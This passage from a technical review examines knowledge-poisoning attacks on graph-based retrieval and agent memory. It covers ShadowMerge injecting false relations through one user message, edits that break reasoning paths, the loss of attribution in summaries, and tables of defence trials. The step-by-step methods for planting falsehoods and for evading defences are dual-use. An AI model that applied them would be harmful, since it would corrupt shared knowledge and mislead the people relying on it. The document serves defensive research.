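| Microsoft GraphRAG, war page | 347 | 327 | 56% | 379 | 390 | 28% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104 | 97 | 58% | 119 | 121 | 35% |
| LightRAG, war page | 436 | 405 | 43% | 388 | 378 | 14% |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163 | 131 | 39% | 175 | 167 | 23% |

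These numbers don't fit the proposed mechanism very well. If single entities had split into several, each graph should have gained entities, but all four lost some. The losses are also large for so few edits. On the war page, Microsoft GraphRAG lost 151 of its original entities and 274 of its original relations after edits to 60 words, or more than two entities and four relations per edited word.

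Much of this turnover may come from rebuilding the graph rather than from the attack, because extraction varies from run to run. A second graph built from the clean text would measure this, but Wen and colleagues don't report one. The synonym test is a partial substitute, since it also required rebuilding the graph and accuracy fell by only 5 to 10 points. Rebuilding alone therefore probably can't explain a loss of 45 points.

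LogicPoison, an attack presented at the 2026 ACL conference on language processing, breaks reasoning paths by swapping entities for others of the same type. In the Marlow Dam collection, the attacker could replace Ferris with another town, Norwick, in the sentence about drinking water. The sentence would still be fluent, and the extracting model would still record a dam that supplies a town. But the graph would no longer have a path from Ferris through the dam to the Hale Company, so the system couldn't follow it to find who built the dam that supplies Ferris, even though every statement about the builder would still be true.

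### How far the results on edited text generalize

Wen and colleagues tried three ways of detecting the edits and measured each with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged chunks that the attacker had changed) with recall (the share of changed chunks that the detector flagged). A filter that flagged text to which a small language model assigned low probability scored 0.07 on the targeted edits and 0.04 on the universal ones. A larger language model that classified chunks as clean or poisoned after seeing a few examples did best, at 0.13 and 0.11.

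The third detector, which the paper tested only on the universal attack, compared the meaning of the original and edited texts and scored 0.07. An operator who has the original doesn't need to compare meanings, because a word-by-word comparison would show every edit. The low scores therefore apply mainly to operators who receive a document for the first time or don't keep old versions.

The share of changed text is probably larger than the paper states. *The Little Prince* is much too short to contain 94,496 words. That figure could be the number of characters, which would correspond to about 17,000 words. The graph also has only 104 entities, which would be very few for a text of 94,496 words. If the totals are in characters but the edits are in words, an average targeted edit changed about 0.9 percent of the book instead of 0.16 percent, which is still a small share but more than "a few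 words".

The small size of the collections is a more serious limit. The targeted attack was tested on three texts and the universal attack on two, and the largest graph had 436 entities, about a twentieth as many as Edge and colleagues' podcast graph. In a large collection, dozens of documents may mention the same important fact. Rewriting three chunks would leave most of those mentions intact, and the attacker may not be able to edit all the documents. A fact that appears only once would be just as exposed in a large collection as in a small one, if the attacker can edit the page it is on. The results therefore probably apply best to obscure facts and to collections built around a single authoritative document, such as a manual.

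### False relations in an agent's memory

Some software lets people change a graph without editing any document. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and can use tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. Many agents store preferences, facts and earlier results in a memory for later conversations. Simple memories keep pieces of text and search them by similarity. A graph memory builds a graph from conversations, much as GraphRAG does from documents, and retrieves the relations around the entities mentioned in a new question.

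If several users share an agent's memory, what one of them writes can change what the agent tells another. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who has only an ordinary user account. The attacker sends the agent one message and can't see the graph, the extraction or the search results. They need to know roughly what another user will ask and what the right answer is, and can often get both from public sources.

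The false statement has to be stored as a relation that competes with an existing one. A graph memory often standardizes relation types, so it may treat "built by" and "constructed by" as the same type. Luo and colleagues use the term "relation channel" for a set of types that the memory treats as equivalent or retrieves together. If the memory contains (MARLOW DAM, built by, HALE COMPANY), the attacker wants it to store (MARLOW DAM, constructed by, CORVIN WORKS) as well. The two relations share an entity and a channel but give different values, so a question that retrieves one is likely to retrieve the other. According to the paper, current graph memories accept both and leave the answering model to resolve the conflict.

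The attacker can influence two steps before the model writes its answer. If *m* is the probability that the memory stores the false relation in the right place, and *r* is the probability that the search retrieves it once it is there, then the false relation reaches the answering model with probability

*m* × *r*.

ShadowMerge tries to raise both. It first picks an entity from the expected question that a language model extracts reliably and that is unlikely to be confused with another. It then chooses a relation type close to the presumed true one and a false value in the same format. Last, it searches for wording that resembles the expected question more than unrelated ones and still lets a model extract the relation. Throughout, it uses public models and data in place of the hidden system.

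Luo and colleagues ran the attack on agents that used Mem0, an open-source memory system, as a graph memory. The agents answered medical research questions from the PubMedQA benchmark, chose products from WebShop, and completed risky tasks, such as sharing files or sending payments, with simulated tools from ToolEmu. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, which also extracted the relations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. Both models are much newer than GPT-4o-mini, the model used for most results on GraphRAG.

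The experimenters ran 113 attacks, each on its own copy of the memory. For each attack, they wrote 20 interactions about other subjects to the memory, then one true interaction about the target, then the attacker's message. They then asked five questions related to the target and ten unrelated ones, for totals of 565 and 1,130 across all attacks.

Three other attacks served as baselines. The first was a plain false statement. The second adapted MINJA, an attack on text memories that plants a link between an expected question and a wrong answer. The third adapted GragPoison, using one false relation and up to three supporting statements, all sent as ordinary messages. The table gives targeted attack success rates in percent.

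| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0 | 44.1 | 7.6 | 28.9 |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| GragPoison, adapted | 13.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |

The agents still answered 97.3 percent of the unrelated questions correctly, compared with 98.4 percent without an attack, so an operator who checked only general performance would probably not notice the attack.

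Newer models didn't prevent the attack. On a smaller sample of ten attacks per benchmark, ShadowMerge succeeded 91.3 percent of the time when GPT-5.5 both extracted the relations and answered the questions. The rate was 96.7 percent when DeepSeek-V4 Pro answered the questions instead, and 95.3 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. When DeepSeek or Gemini extracted the relations instead, the rates were 86.0 and 96.0 percent, respectively. The sample is too small to rank the models.

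This experiment tracked the false relation through the system, unlike most of the experiments on GraphRAG. On average, the memory stored ShadowMerge's false relation in the right part of the graph in 95.8 percent of cases and retrieved it in 94.8 percent, and the attack succeeded in 93.8 percent. The memory retrieved the adapted GragPoison's false relation in only 57.9 percent of cases. When retrieved, ShadowMerge's relation ranked first 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for GragPoison's.

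These figures imply that the agents almost always followed ShadowMerge's false relation once they had retrieved it. But in the KEPo tests on cancer guidelines, the planted text often reached the answering model without determining the answer. The design of the memory test may account for much of the difference. Each memory held one true interaction about the target and one later, false interaction. An agent's memory is supposed to track changes, such as a customer's new address, so a later statement may look like a legitimate update. The agents also had instructions to use relevant evidence from memory. Reversing the order of the two messages, or adding five true ones, would show how much the result depends on this setup.

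Luo and colleagues varied the number of unrelated interactions. The success rate was 91.3 percent with 20, 97.3 percent with 30 and 90.0 percent with 40. These rates show no sign of a decline, but a memory that many people use could contain thousands of interactions. The paper doesn't report how often the search returned the true relation alongside the false one, so it is unclear how often the agent faced a contradiction.

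The comparison with GragPoison is weak evidence about GragPoison itself, because the adapted form has at most half as many pieces of planted text and faces a different search method. Weakening one part of ShadowMerge at a time is a better test of what makes it work. The success rate fell from 91.3 percent to between 54 and 57 percent when ShadowMerge used a simpler choice of entity, a template for the conflicting relation, or an ordinary paraphrase for the message.

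In one test, having a language model restate a falsehood did not make the attack less successful on average. Before the memory stored the attacker's message, another model rephrased it, with instructions to preserve its meaning. The average success rate stayed at 91.3 percent. The rate fell by 10 points on WebShop and rose by 2 on PubMedQA and 8 on ToolEmu. The attack depends on an entity, a relation and a value, and a faithful paraphrase keeps all three.

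How a memory merges entities seems to affect whether attacks succeed. The experimenters repeated the ToolEmu sample on Graphiti, a graph memory that tracks when facts were true. Graphiti stored every false relation but attached only 80 percent of them to the right entity. The attack success rate was 80 percent, compared with 92 percent on Mem0. The sample had only ten attacks, so this is weak evidence that Graphiti is safer.

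The attack on Mem0 doesn't involve community summaries, and a graph memory, unlike the original GraphRAG, can merge different names for the same entity. In these tests, the attacker didn't have to fabricate any structure, because the memory system built it from one ordinary sentence. For the steps before summarizing, this counts against the intuition that a graph is a defense because structure is harder to fabricate than prose.

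### Evidence from deployed systems

Neither study documents an attack on a system in everyday use. Wen and colleagues built the pipeline they attacked. Luo and colleagues used isolated copies of open-source memory software and public benchmark tasks, with no real accounts or production services. The tools in ToolEmu had no effect outside the simulation. Luo and colleagues say they informed the vendors of affected memory systems, but they don't report a response.

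Such attacks may still have happened unnoticed, because a successful edit produces a fluent answer that cites a trusted document, and an operator could easily mistake it for an ordinary model error. The attack on agent memory also requires the attacker and the victim to share a memory, so it could affect an assistant that serves a whole company or a public help desk from a common memory, but not one that keeps a separate memory for each user.

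## Whether summaries dilute or amplify a falsehood

Most of the attacks described so far could reach an answer through original chunks, entity descriptions or relations, without a community summary. Summaries matter most in global search, where the answering model receives only summaries. A model that condenses many descriptions into one page might omit a planted falsehood or repeat it as one of the few facts on the page.

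### Measuring dilution and amplification

A falsehood's share of a text is

share = statements that assert the falsehood ÷ all factual statements.

An experimenter can calculate the falsehood's share of the claims in the source text, the merged descriptions, the summaries at each level and the answers. A step dilutes the falsehood if that share is lower afterwards than in the source text, and amplifies it if the share is higher. Counting claims is feasible, since Edge and colleagues used Claimify to split answers into simple factual claims and found about 31 per answer.

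Wording matters too. "The Corvin Works built Marlow Dam" is more misleading than "according to a local forum, the Corvin Works built Marlow Dam". So the second measure is

certainty = outright assertions of the falsehood ÷ all assertions of it.

A summary can state a falsehood with more certainty even as the falsehood takes up a smaller share of the text, for example if ten statements attributed to a source become one statement with no attribution. It also helps to calculate the true statement's share, because a reader who sees both versions at least knows the matter is in question.

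A hypothetical collection about the Osk valley contains 10,000 factual statements. Ten planted statements, attributed to a forum, credit the Corvin Works with Marlow Dam, while 40 true ones credit the Hale Company. When the model merges the descriptions of the dam, it could report the disagreement, or it could resolve the contradiction in favor of the Corvin Works and leave out the attribution to the forum.

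| Stage | All statements | False statements, diluted case | Share | Wording | False statements, amplified case | Share | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% | Attributed | 10 | 0.10% | Attributed |
| Merged descriptions | 5,000 | 3 | 0.06% | Attributed | 3 | 0.06% | Outright |
| Lowest-level summaries | 3,000 | 1 | 0.03% | Attributed | 2 | 0.07% | Outright |
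| Highest-level summaries | 150 | 0 | 0% | Absent | 1 | 0.67% | Outright |
| Answer | 30 | 0 | 0% | Absent | 1 | 3.3% | Outright |

Merging lowers the falsehood's share in both cases, because ten planted sentences are reduced to three records, for the dam, the company and the relation between them. In the amplified case, however, the dam is important enough to appear in a highest-level summary, and its supposed builder appears with it. The falsehood's share of the answer is 33 times its share of the source text, and the answer doesn't indicate that the claim came from a forum.

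### How the software chooses the input for a summary

Edge and colleagues rank the relations inside a lowest-level community by the sum of the degrees of their two entities. Starting with the highest sum, the software adds the descriptions of both entities, the description of the relation and any related claims, and continues down the ranking until it reaches the token limit.

In the earlier ranking example, the relation between Marlow Dam and Ferris had a degree sum of 27, and the false relation between the Corvin Works and the dam had 13. If these entities were all in one community, the dam's description would enter the input first and the false relation last. A tight limit would then cut the false relation and the description of the Corvin Works. But if merging had already added "built by the Corvin Works" to the dam's description, the falsehood would be at the top of the input. Ranking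 by degree does not protect against a false statement about a prominent entity once the statement is in that entity's description.

At the lowest level, the input limit probably cuts very little. Mintlify's *Community detection*, which quotes parts of the code, gives a default maximum of 10 entities per lowest-level community and 16,000 tokens of input per summary. Ten entities form 45 pairs, so there can be at most 90 relations if each pair has one in each direction. Descriptions of all 10 entities and 90 relations would fit if they averaged 160 tokens, and real communities have far fewer relations. Unless descriptions are very long or the operator has turned on claims, the planted relation will usually be in the model's input, and whether it gets into the summary will depend on what the model selects from that input.

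In the design by Edge and colleagues, the software summarizes higher-level communities differently. If all the descriptions in a community fit within the limit, the software uses them directly. Otherwise, it ranks the smaller communities inside by the length of their descriptions and, starting with the longest, replaces each one's descriptions with its summary until everything fits.

Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens, and a broad community contains three smaller ones with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens of descriptions. Replacing the largest set with a 600-token summary cuts the total from 10,000 to 4,600, so the other two communities keep their full descriptions. A falsehood in the largest community can then reach the higher level only if that summary mentions it, while a falsehood in the smallest arrives in its original description.

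A falsehood can therefore be more effective in an obscure part of the graph than in a well-documented one. For the same reason, supporting relations have two opposing effects. They raise the degree of the false relation's entities, but they add descriptions to its community, which makes the software more likely to replace those descriptions with a summary.

Mintlify describes a simpler arrangement, in which the model writes the summary of a broad community from the summaries of the smaller ones, so a falsehood reaches the broad summary only if the summaries at every level below repeat it. Mintlify also lists excerpts from the original chunks among the material for a summary, which the paper by Edge and colleagues does not. Such excerpts might show the model that a claim came from a forum. An operator would have to check the installed version to know which account applies. Level 0 is the most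 detailed level in Mintlify's account but the broadest in the paper.

The model also rates the importance of each finished summary from 1 to 10. Under the rule in the paper, this rating doesn't affect what goes into higher-level summaries, but some search methods use it to choose between communities. The rating doesn't measure reliability, so a false report of cracks in the dam could plausibly raise the rating of a whole community, while a false claim about who built the dam probably wouldn't.

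### How much room each level leaves

Edge and colleagues' figures for their two collections show that the space shrinks sharply toward the top of the hierarchy. The averages below are calculated from their totals, on the assumption that every entity belongs to a community at every level.

| Collection and level | Summaries | Entities per summary | Tokens per summary | Tokens per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
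| Podcasts, highest | 34 | 252 | 784 | 3 |
| Podcasts, second | 367 | 23 | 615 | 26 |
| Podcasts, third | 969 | 9 | 584 | 66 |
| Podcasts, lowest | 1,310 | 7 | 570 | 87 |
| News, highest | 55 | 286 | 723 | 3 |
| News, second | 555 | 28 | 635 | 22 |
| News, third | 1,797 | 9 | 546 | 62 |
| News, lowest | 2,142 | 7 | 532 | 72 |

A lowest-level summary has room for two or three sentences about each entity. A highest-level summary has only three tokens per entity, hardly enough for a name, so it must leave most entities out. A planted company with one relation should often appear in a lowest-level summary but rarely in a highest-level one, unless it is connected to something important.

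Disappearing is the normal fate of any minor statement, true or false. To find out whether a falsehood does better or worse than other statements, one has to compare survival rates:

expected share at a level = share of source text × (chance that the falsehood survives ÷ chance that an average statement survives).

The highest-level podcast summaries have 2.6 percent as many tokens as the transcripts. If statements are about equally long in both and the summaries don't repeat themselves, an average statement has a 2.6 percent chance of surviving. A falsehood with a 10 percent chance would therefore make up, on average, nearly four times as large a share of the summaries as of the transcripts. It would be missing from the summaries in about nine collections out of ten, and in the other its share would be 38 times as large as in the transcripts. An average across many attacks would hide this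 split, so experimenters should report how often the falsehood survives as well as its average share.

A short, general statement about a prominent entity probably has the best chance of surviving summarization, because it suits an overview. Specific figures are probably less likely to survive. In an example Microsoft published to compare two forms of global search on news articles, both answers describe falling vaccination rates, but only the one that drew on deeper, more detailed summaries states that coverage among US kindergartners fell from 95.2 to 93.1 percent. This is only one example, and the other search may have had the figure in its input but left it out of the answer. Still, it suggests that summarization is more likely to remove a planted false number than a false description of a trend.

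### How a claim loses its source

With four levels of summaries, the model can rewrite a claim up to six times by the time it reaches the highest level: once during extraction, once during merging and up to four times in the summaries. It can rewrite the claim twice more during a global search, in the partial and final answers, for a total of eight. An older version of Microsoft's documentation adds another step, in which the model condenses each finished community report for quick reference.

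Suppose each rewrite that keeps a claim has an independent 90 percent chance of also keeping its attribution. A claim that survives all eight rewrites then has a 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, chance of still having its attribution. Later steps usually can't restore a lost attribution, because the model no longer has the original wording. The model can add its own doubts if it detects a contradiction, but merging may already have removed it. Claims that survive should therefore tend to sound more certain after these rewrites.

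Edge and colleagues report a result that fits this expectation. One of their criteria, "empowerment", was how well an answer helps a reader understand a topic and make an informed judgment. GraphRAG had mixed results on it against both conventional RAG and direct summarization of the source text. They had a language model analyze the reasons for the verdicts, and it identified specific examples, quotations and citations as key. They suggest changing the extraction prompts to retain more of these details. This implies that the pipeline was losing material that could help a reader judge a claim, although they didn't measure the loss.

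Summaries sometimes preserve attribution. One answer in the vaccination example mentions "the false claim linking the MMR vaccine to autism", so the falsehood passed through the summaries with a correct label. But news articles usually call this famous claim false, and the model could also have recognized it from its training. Neither safeguard would apply to a made-up claim about who built an obscure dam.

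The citations in the same answers are of limited help because they refer to numbered community reports, which the model also wrote, rather than to source documents. A citation looks the same whether the claim came from one planted sentence or from 50 independent articles.

Edge and colleagues generated a test question for the news collection about which health articles contradict each other. This question would be a good test of whether disagreement survives merging and summarizing. But the comparison had no correct answers to check against, so the results don't show whether GraphRAG found real contradictions.

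### Selection during global search

A falsehood that survives in a summary still has to get into the final answer, and how hard that is depends on the summary's community level. Edge and colleagues gave the model 8,000 tokens of context for each partial answer and for the final one. The highest-level podcast summaries fill about four batches of that size, so all four partial answers could fit in the final context even if each were nearly 2,000 tokens long. The lowest-level summaries fill about 94 batches, so their partial answers would all fit only if they averaged no more than about 85 tokens.

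The stage at which most false statements are dropped therefore depends on the level of the search. At the highest level, most are gone before anyone asks a question, but any that remain have little competition. At the lowest level, the summaries contain more false statements, and the software has to discard more partial answers. Edge and colleagues found about 32 to 34 claims per GraphRAG answer at every level, although the number of candidates for inclusion changes 28-fold.

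Dynamic community selection changes these odds again. As Microsoft describes it, a model starts at the top of the hierarchy and rates each summary's relevance to the question. The software drops any irrelevant summary and all the communities below it. In tests on Associated Press news articles, this reduced the number of summaries read from about 1,500 to an average of 470 when both methods were limited to the same level of the hierarchy.

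If the summary that contains a falsehood is among the 470, the falsehood's share of the material roughly triples. The summary's chances of being included depend largely on the true content around the falsehood. If a broad summary is relevant, the search continues to the detailed summaries beneath it, even if the broad one doesn't mention the falsehood. When the search could continue to deeper levels, it read more summaries than the ordinary method for 29 of 50 questions. Searching the deeper levels could therefore bring back a falsehood that the higher-level summaries had left out.

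### Attacks that worked without summaries

GragPoison doesn't need community summaries, since it worked about as well on LightRAG, which *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) also describes as forming no communities. Summaries could still be harmful, but the experiments barely tested them because Liang and colleagues concentrated on local search and left little room for summaries. GragPoison did 3 to 5 points better on nano-graphrag, which writes summaries, than on LightRAG, but Microsoft GraphRAG also writes them and showed no consistent difference from LightRAG. The gap could come from other differences between the systems.

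Their test with larger collections, in which attack success barely fell, is also weak evidence about dilution by summaries. Local search looks for text that matches the question, so thousands of unrelated documents make little difference. The model writes community summaries before anyone asks a question, so the planted statement gains no advantage from matching one. For summaries, a falsehood's share of its own community should matter more than its share of the whole collection.

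Wen and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat small communities as more vulnerable to edits. They also say that the rewritten passages become embedded in the summaries. But their results concern answers and the contents of the graph, so they don't show how prominently or confidently the summaries stated the false claims.

### Tests of poisoned global search

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test because they attacked nano-graphrag's global search, which answers from community summaries. On average, as noted earlier, every attack succeeded less often there than in local search. The results for individual question sets are more informative. Each cell gives the success rate in global search, the rate in local search, and the first as a percentage of the second. CorruptRAG is the refinement of passage poisoning mentioned earlier.

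| Attack | Graph-Story | Graph-Medical | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage poisoning | 15.4 / 51.5 (30%) | 10.4 / 15.2 (68%) | 6.3 / 53.6 (12%) |
| GragPoison | 12.9 / 52.4 (25%) | 12.6 / 28.7 (44%) | 6.7 / 80.2 (8%) |
| CorruptRAG | 25.7 / 48.5 (53%) | 19.6 / 34.2 (57%) | 10.8 / 79.7 (14%) |
| KEPo | 41.6 / 70.3 (59%) | 43.3 / 63.2 (69%) | 10.3 / 83.2 (12%) |

On MuSiQue, global search reduced the success of all four attacks to about a tenth of the local rate. MuSiQue questions ask for specific facts, which summaries have the least room for. On the cancer guidelines, the attacks kept roughly half to two thirds of their local success rate under global search. Many of those questions are broad, such as the one about the main methods of diagnosing rectal cancer, and a false answer to a broad question is well suited to a summary. The pattern fits the idea that summarizing dilutes false details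 more than false generalities.

It could have other causes, though. Passage poisoning on the medical set starts from a local rate of only 15.2 percent, so its high percentage is weak evidence. The collections also differ in subject, length and writing style. Missing facts can't explain all the results either, because KEPo succeeded on 7.0 percent of the MuSiQue questions that global search had answered correctly before the attack. In those cases, the summaries may have contained the true fact, or the model may have already known the answer.

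Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates in global search to the ranking of communities. They argue that KEPo partly avoids this problem by attaching the falsehood to a genuine community that the search would select anyway. This matches how a false statement can enter a summary through the description of a prominent entity. It also fits the small benefit from linking several planted texts, since a larger false community would add little if the genuine one already carries the falsehood into the search.

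But a low success rate in this test can arise in at least three ways:

- The summary left the falsehood out, which is dilution.
- The summary contained the falsehood, but nano-graphrag didn't rank that summary high enough to use it.
- The answering model read the falsehood and rejected it, or mentioned it together with the truth.

Global search tends to produce broad answers that cover many points, so it may be more likely to include both the true and false versions. These tests define success strictly, so they count such an answer as a failed attack even though the falsehood reached the reader.

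The result may not apply to Microsoft GraphRAG, which doesn't rank summaries in this way. Chen and colleagues say that ranking summaries and reading all of them perform comparably on small research datasets, but they don't compare how planted text affects the two methods.

Chen and colleagues say that LightRAG's global mode ranks community reports, but both Neo4j's account and the paper on Alzheimer's research contradict this. If LightRAG forms no communities, the results for its global mode don't belong in this comparison.

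Chen and colleagues used all three types of question from the benchmark behind the fiction and medical sets, but report only combined rates. The types are questions about single facts, questions that require several steps of reasoning, and questions that require a summary of scattered information. A breakdown by type would have helped because the summary questions are closest to what people use global search for.

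### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measured how often a planted claim appeared in the merged descriptions, the summaries at each level and the answers. The evidence on dilution and amplification is therefore indirect, and comes from the software's design, the length of the text it produces and the success of attacks as measured in the final answers.

In the closest experiment on restating a falsehood, Luo and colleagues had a model paraphrase an attacker's message before it was stored in an agent's memory, and the attack's average success rate stayed the same. A single rewrite therefore need not weaken a false claim. But that model had to preserve the meaning of one message, while a model writing a community summary has to choose among many descriptions, some of which may contradict the claim.

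GraphRAG stores the descriptions and summaries it produces, so a direct test would not require new software. An experimenter could plant a false statement, search for it in each set of stored texts, and record how it is worded there. The same procedure would work for systems that build a hierarchy of summaries without a graph, several of which Edge and colleagues cite as related work.

Such a test would need a control. If a false statement planted in three documents is missing from the summaries, it may have been dropped because it was rare rather than because it was false. The experimenter should also plant a true statement of the same kind, equally rare, about an equally prominent entity. Only a difference in how often the two reach the summaries would show that the model filters out falsehoods. The experimenter would also have to rebuild the index several times, because extraction may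 keep a statement in one run and miss it in the next.

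## Trials of defences

A defence against injected text can act before a document is indexed, when a user asks a question, after retrieval, or after the model drafts an answer. Most defences tested on graph systems barely lowered the success rate of attacks. The two that did much better both used information about where the text came from.

### Spotting planted text by how it reads

Liang and colleagues tested whether perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, can detect planted text. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen planted text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Perplexity scored 0.53 in one comparison and 0.68 in another.

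Even the better AUC, 0.68, would be of little use to an operator. If the perplexities of clean and planted text follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean text catches about 16 percent of planted text at that AUC, and about 6 percent at 0.53. In a collection with 10,000 clean chunks and 100 planted ones, the better detector would flag 500 clean chunks and find about 16 planted ones. The detectors that Wen and colleagues tried on edited text also did poorly.

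The operator also has to choose the cutoff without knowing how much planted text there is. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which compares ten defenses for conventional RAG, includes a detector calibrated on sets in which 34 percent of the passages were planted. In the tests, that share ranged from 9 to 75 percent. A cutoff that balances missed attacks against false alarms at one share can be a poor choice at another.

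### Labels that mark doubtful text

Trust labels did far better. Liang and colleagues scored clean text 5 out of 5 and planted text 3 out of 5. With these labels, the success rate of GragPoison, their attack on relations that several questions share, fell from 89.2 to 45.7 percent. According to He, this was the most effective defence in their study.

But Liang and colleagues already knew which texts they had planted, while a real operator would have to work that out, which is most of the problem. If the operator gave the low score to the planted text in only 60 percent of attacks, and labels had the same effect as in the trial, the overall success rate would be about 63 percent. The trial also can't show how often a label of 3 would make the model disregard a true statement, because no true text had a low score.

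*Ranking Is Not Deciding* is more explicit about this problem. The experimenters assigned the source identities themselves, and identity alone perfectly separated planted passages from clean ones. They therefore state that none of their results on trust count as detection.

Even with perfect labels, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. He's explanation is that the search still retrieves labeled text and the model can still treat it as true. Merging could also contribute, since a condensed description may lose the label that the original chunk keeps.

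### Changing the question or the prompt

Rephrasing the user's question lowered GragPoison's success rate by only 0 to 2.9 percentage points. This defence suits passage poisoning, which copies the expected question into the planted text. It probably does little against GragPoison because local search matches questions with entity descriptions, and any rewording of a question about the dam that supplies Ferris still has to mention Ferris.

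Letting the model use its own knowledge lowered the rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points. GragPoison's story about a recent change is meant to get around that knowledge.

Liang and colleagues also compared the model's reasoning over repeated runs. This check can help only if poisoned answers vary differently from clean ones. But once a falsehood is in the index, every run can use the same stored text and reach the same wrong answer.

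Chen and colleagues tried three defenses against KEPo, their attack that presents a falsehood as the latest development. The first rephrased the question, the second added a trusted instruction meant to override commands in the retrieved text, and the third scanned that text for commands and off-topic phrases. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The undefended rates match those for global search on nano-graphrag.

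| Defense | Fiction questions | Cancer questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| Rephrasing the question | 41.3 | 43.2 |
| Overriding instruction | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Scan for suspicious phrases | 41.0 | 42.9 |

None of these differences means much, because sampling error alone would be about 1.6 points even with 1,000 questions. Two of the defenses, the scan and the instruction, were also designed for a different attack. KEPo's text is a plausible history of the subject, so there are no commands for the scan to find or the instruction to override.

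### Three defenses in every combination

One researcher tested defences at three stages of a LightRAG system that answers questions about building regulations, separately and in every combination. An attack modelled on GragPoison targeted 72 questions, and another 78 served as controls. He asked each question three times. The attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained no correct value and was not a refusal.

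The first defense, a chunk filter, ranks retrieved chunks by

score = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier,

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. Trust depends on a list of approved documents, with a hash for each one, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A chunk from an approved, unaltered document has a trust value of 2 and a chunk from an unlisted document has −1. The outlier term penalizes near-duplicates and chunks that only one search route found.

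The relation check compares numbers in retrieved relations with a table of 145 values from the regulations. If the table lists a minimum stair width of 800 millimeters and a relation gives 700, the software deletes the relation.

The answer check uses a small language model to judge whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the draft answer, contradicts it or does neither. If any sentence is unsupported or contradicted, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

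All figures in the table are percentages of answers, with refusals counted as incorrect. The last column is calculated from the totals in the thesis.

| Defenses in use | Attack success | Refused, targeted questions | Correct, targeted questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 87.6 |
| Chunk filter | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| Relation check | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
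| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| Chunk filter and relation check | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 89.3 |
| Chunk filter and answer check | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.5 |
| Relation check and answer check | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 20.5 |
| All three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 26.1 |

**The chunk filter** was the only defence that made answers to targeted questions substantially more accurate. It raised their accuracy almost to that of answers to the other questions, without causing any refusals. In one run with all three defences, the search found about 55 planted chunks per targeted question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the answering model came from a planted document. The filter does not judge content, so it would also have excluded an unlisted document full of true statements.

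The defence's effect on clean accuracy depends on its settings. On an index without planted text, every chunk has the same trust value, so trust can't change their order. In the main version, clean accuracy stayed the same, and the statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 4.64 points. A version that compared search routes differently in its outlier term lost 32 points.

**The relation check** had no measurable effect. Adding it changed accuracy on targeted questions by less than 3 points, while the undefended system's accuracy varied between 38.9 and 47.2 percent across repeats. The table of values applied to only 67 of the 150 questions. More importantly, the attack made false claims about where a rule applies, which a table of numbers can't contradict. Deleting a relation also left the planted chunks in place.

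**The answer check** lowered attack success mainly by refusing to answer. In the main run, it withheld answers only when the evidence didn't confirm them, and it never found a contradiction. The refusals were partly due to the setup. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checking model compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks and seldom found clear support. A check against the exact passage might refuse less often.

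Checking an answer against its own evidence has a deeper weakness, because planted text supports the wrong answer. Without the chunk filter, the checking model tended to be more confident about incorrect answers than correct ones, with the correct answer rated higher in only 21 percent of comparisons. With the filter, this rose to 58 percent.

The defences also interfered with each other. The chunk filter raised accuracy on targeted questions by 43.5 points on its own but by only 14.8 when the answer check was also on, because the check withheld many answers that the filter had made correct.

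### Why the success rate is not enough

Before the trial, He defined an acceptable defense as one that at least halved the attack success rate and brought it to 10 percent or lower. The undefended rate was 15.7 percent, so the limit was 7.9 percent. Six of the seven combinations met this standard, including one that answered fewer than 5 percent of targeted questions correctly.

The reason is that every answer to a targeted question falls into one of four groups:

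correct + attacker's answer + other errors + refusals = 100 percent.

A defence can reduce the attacker's share by increasing any of the other three. With the chunk filter alone, the shares were 85.6, 2.3, 12.0 and 0 percent. With all three defences, they were 16.7, 0, 3.7 and 79.6 percent. The system with all three defences looks better if attack success is the only measure.

A refusal can be useful. Someone who needs the width of an escape stair is better off being told to check the regulations than being given a wrong number. But the full defense also withheld 73 percent of answers to questions that nobody had attacked, and people would soon stop using such a system. Studies therefore need to report the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions alongside attack success. He found that earlier studies of defenses did not report the share of refusals, although Dahal and Xiong do ask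 how a defense changes clean answers.

Without any defense, the attack did more harm than its success rate reflects. Accuracy was 45 points lower on targeted questions than on the others, but the attacker's value replaced the correct one in only 15.7 percent of answers. Most of the damage was missing or incomplete values.

### Attackers who know the defense

He also wrote three attacks, each designed to get around one of the defences. Against the full defence, none succeeded on a majority of repeats for any question. But the chunk filter had removed every planted chunk, so the trial couldn't show whether the attacks worked against the other two defences. The attack on the filter improved the planted chunks' similarity and outlier scores, but the filter still removed them because the attack couldn't add their documents to the approved list.

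A second test used only the answer check. The attack designed for it got an answer in 17 of 213 attempts, compared with 5 for the ordinary attack. However, the attack designed for the chunk filter, which wasn't running, got 18, so the gain can't be credited to designing the attack for the answer check. A planned loop that would have let the attacker revise its text in response to the checker's verdicts never ran.

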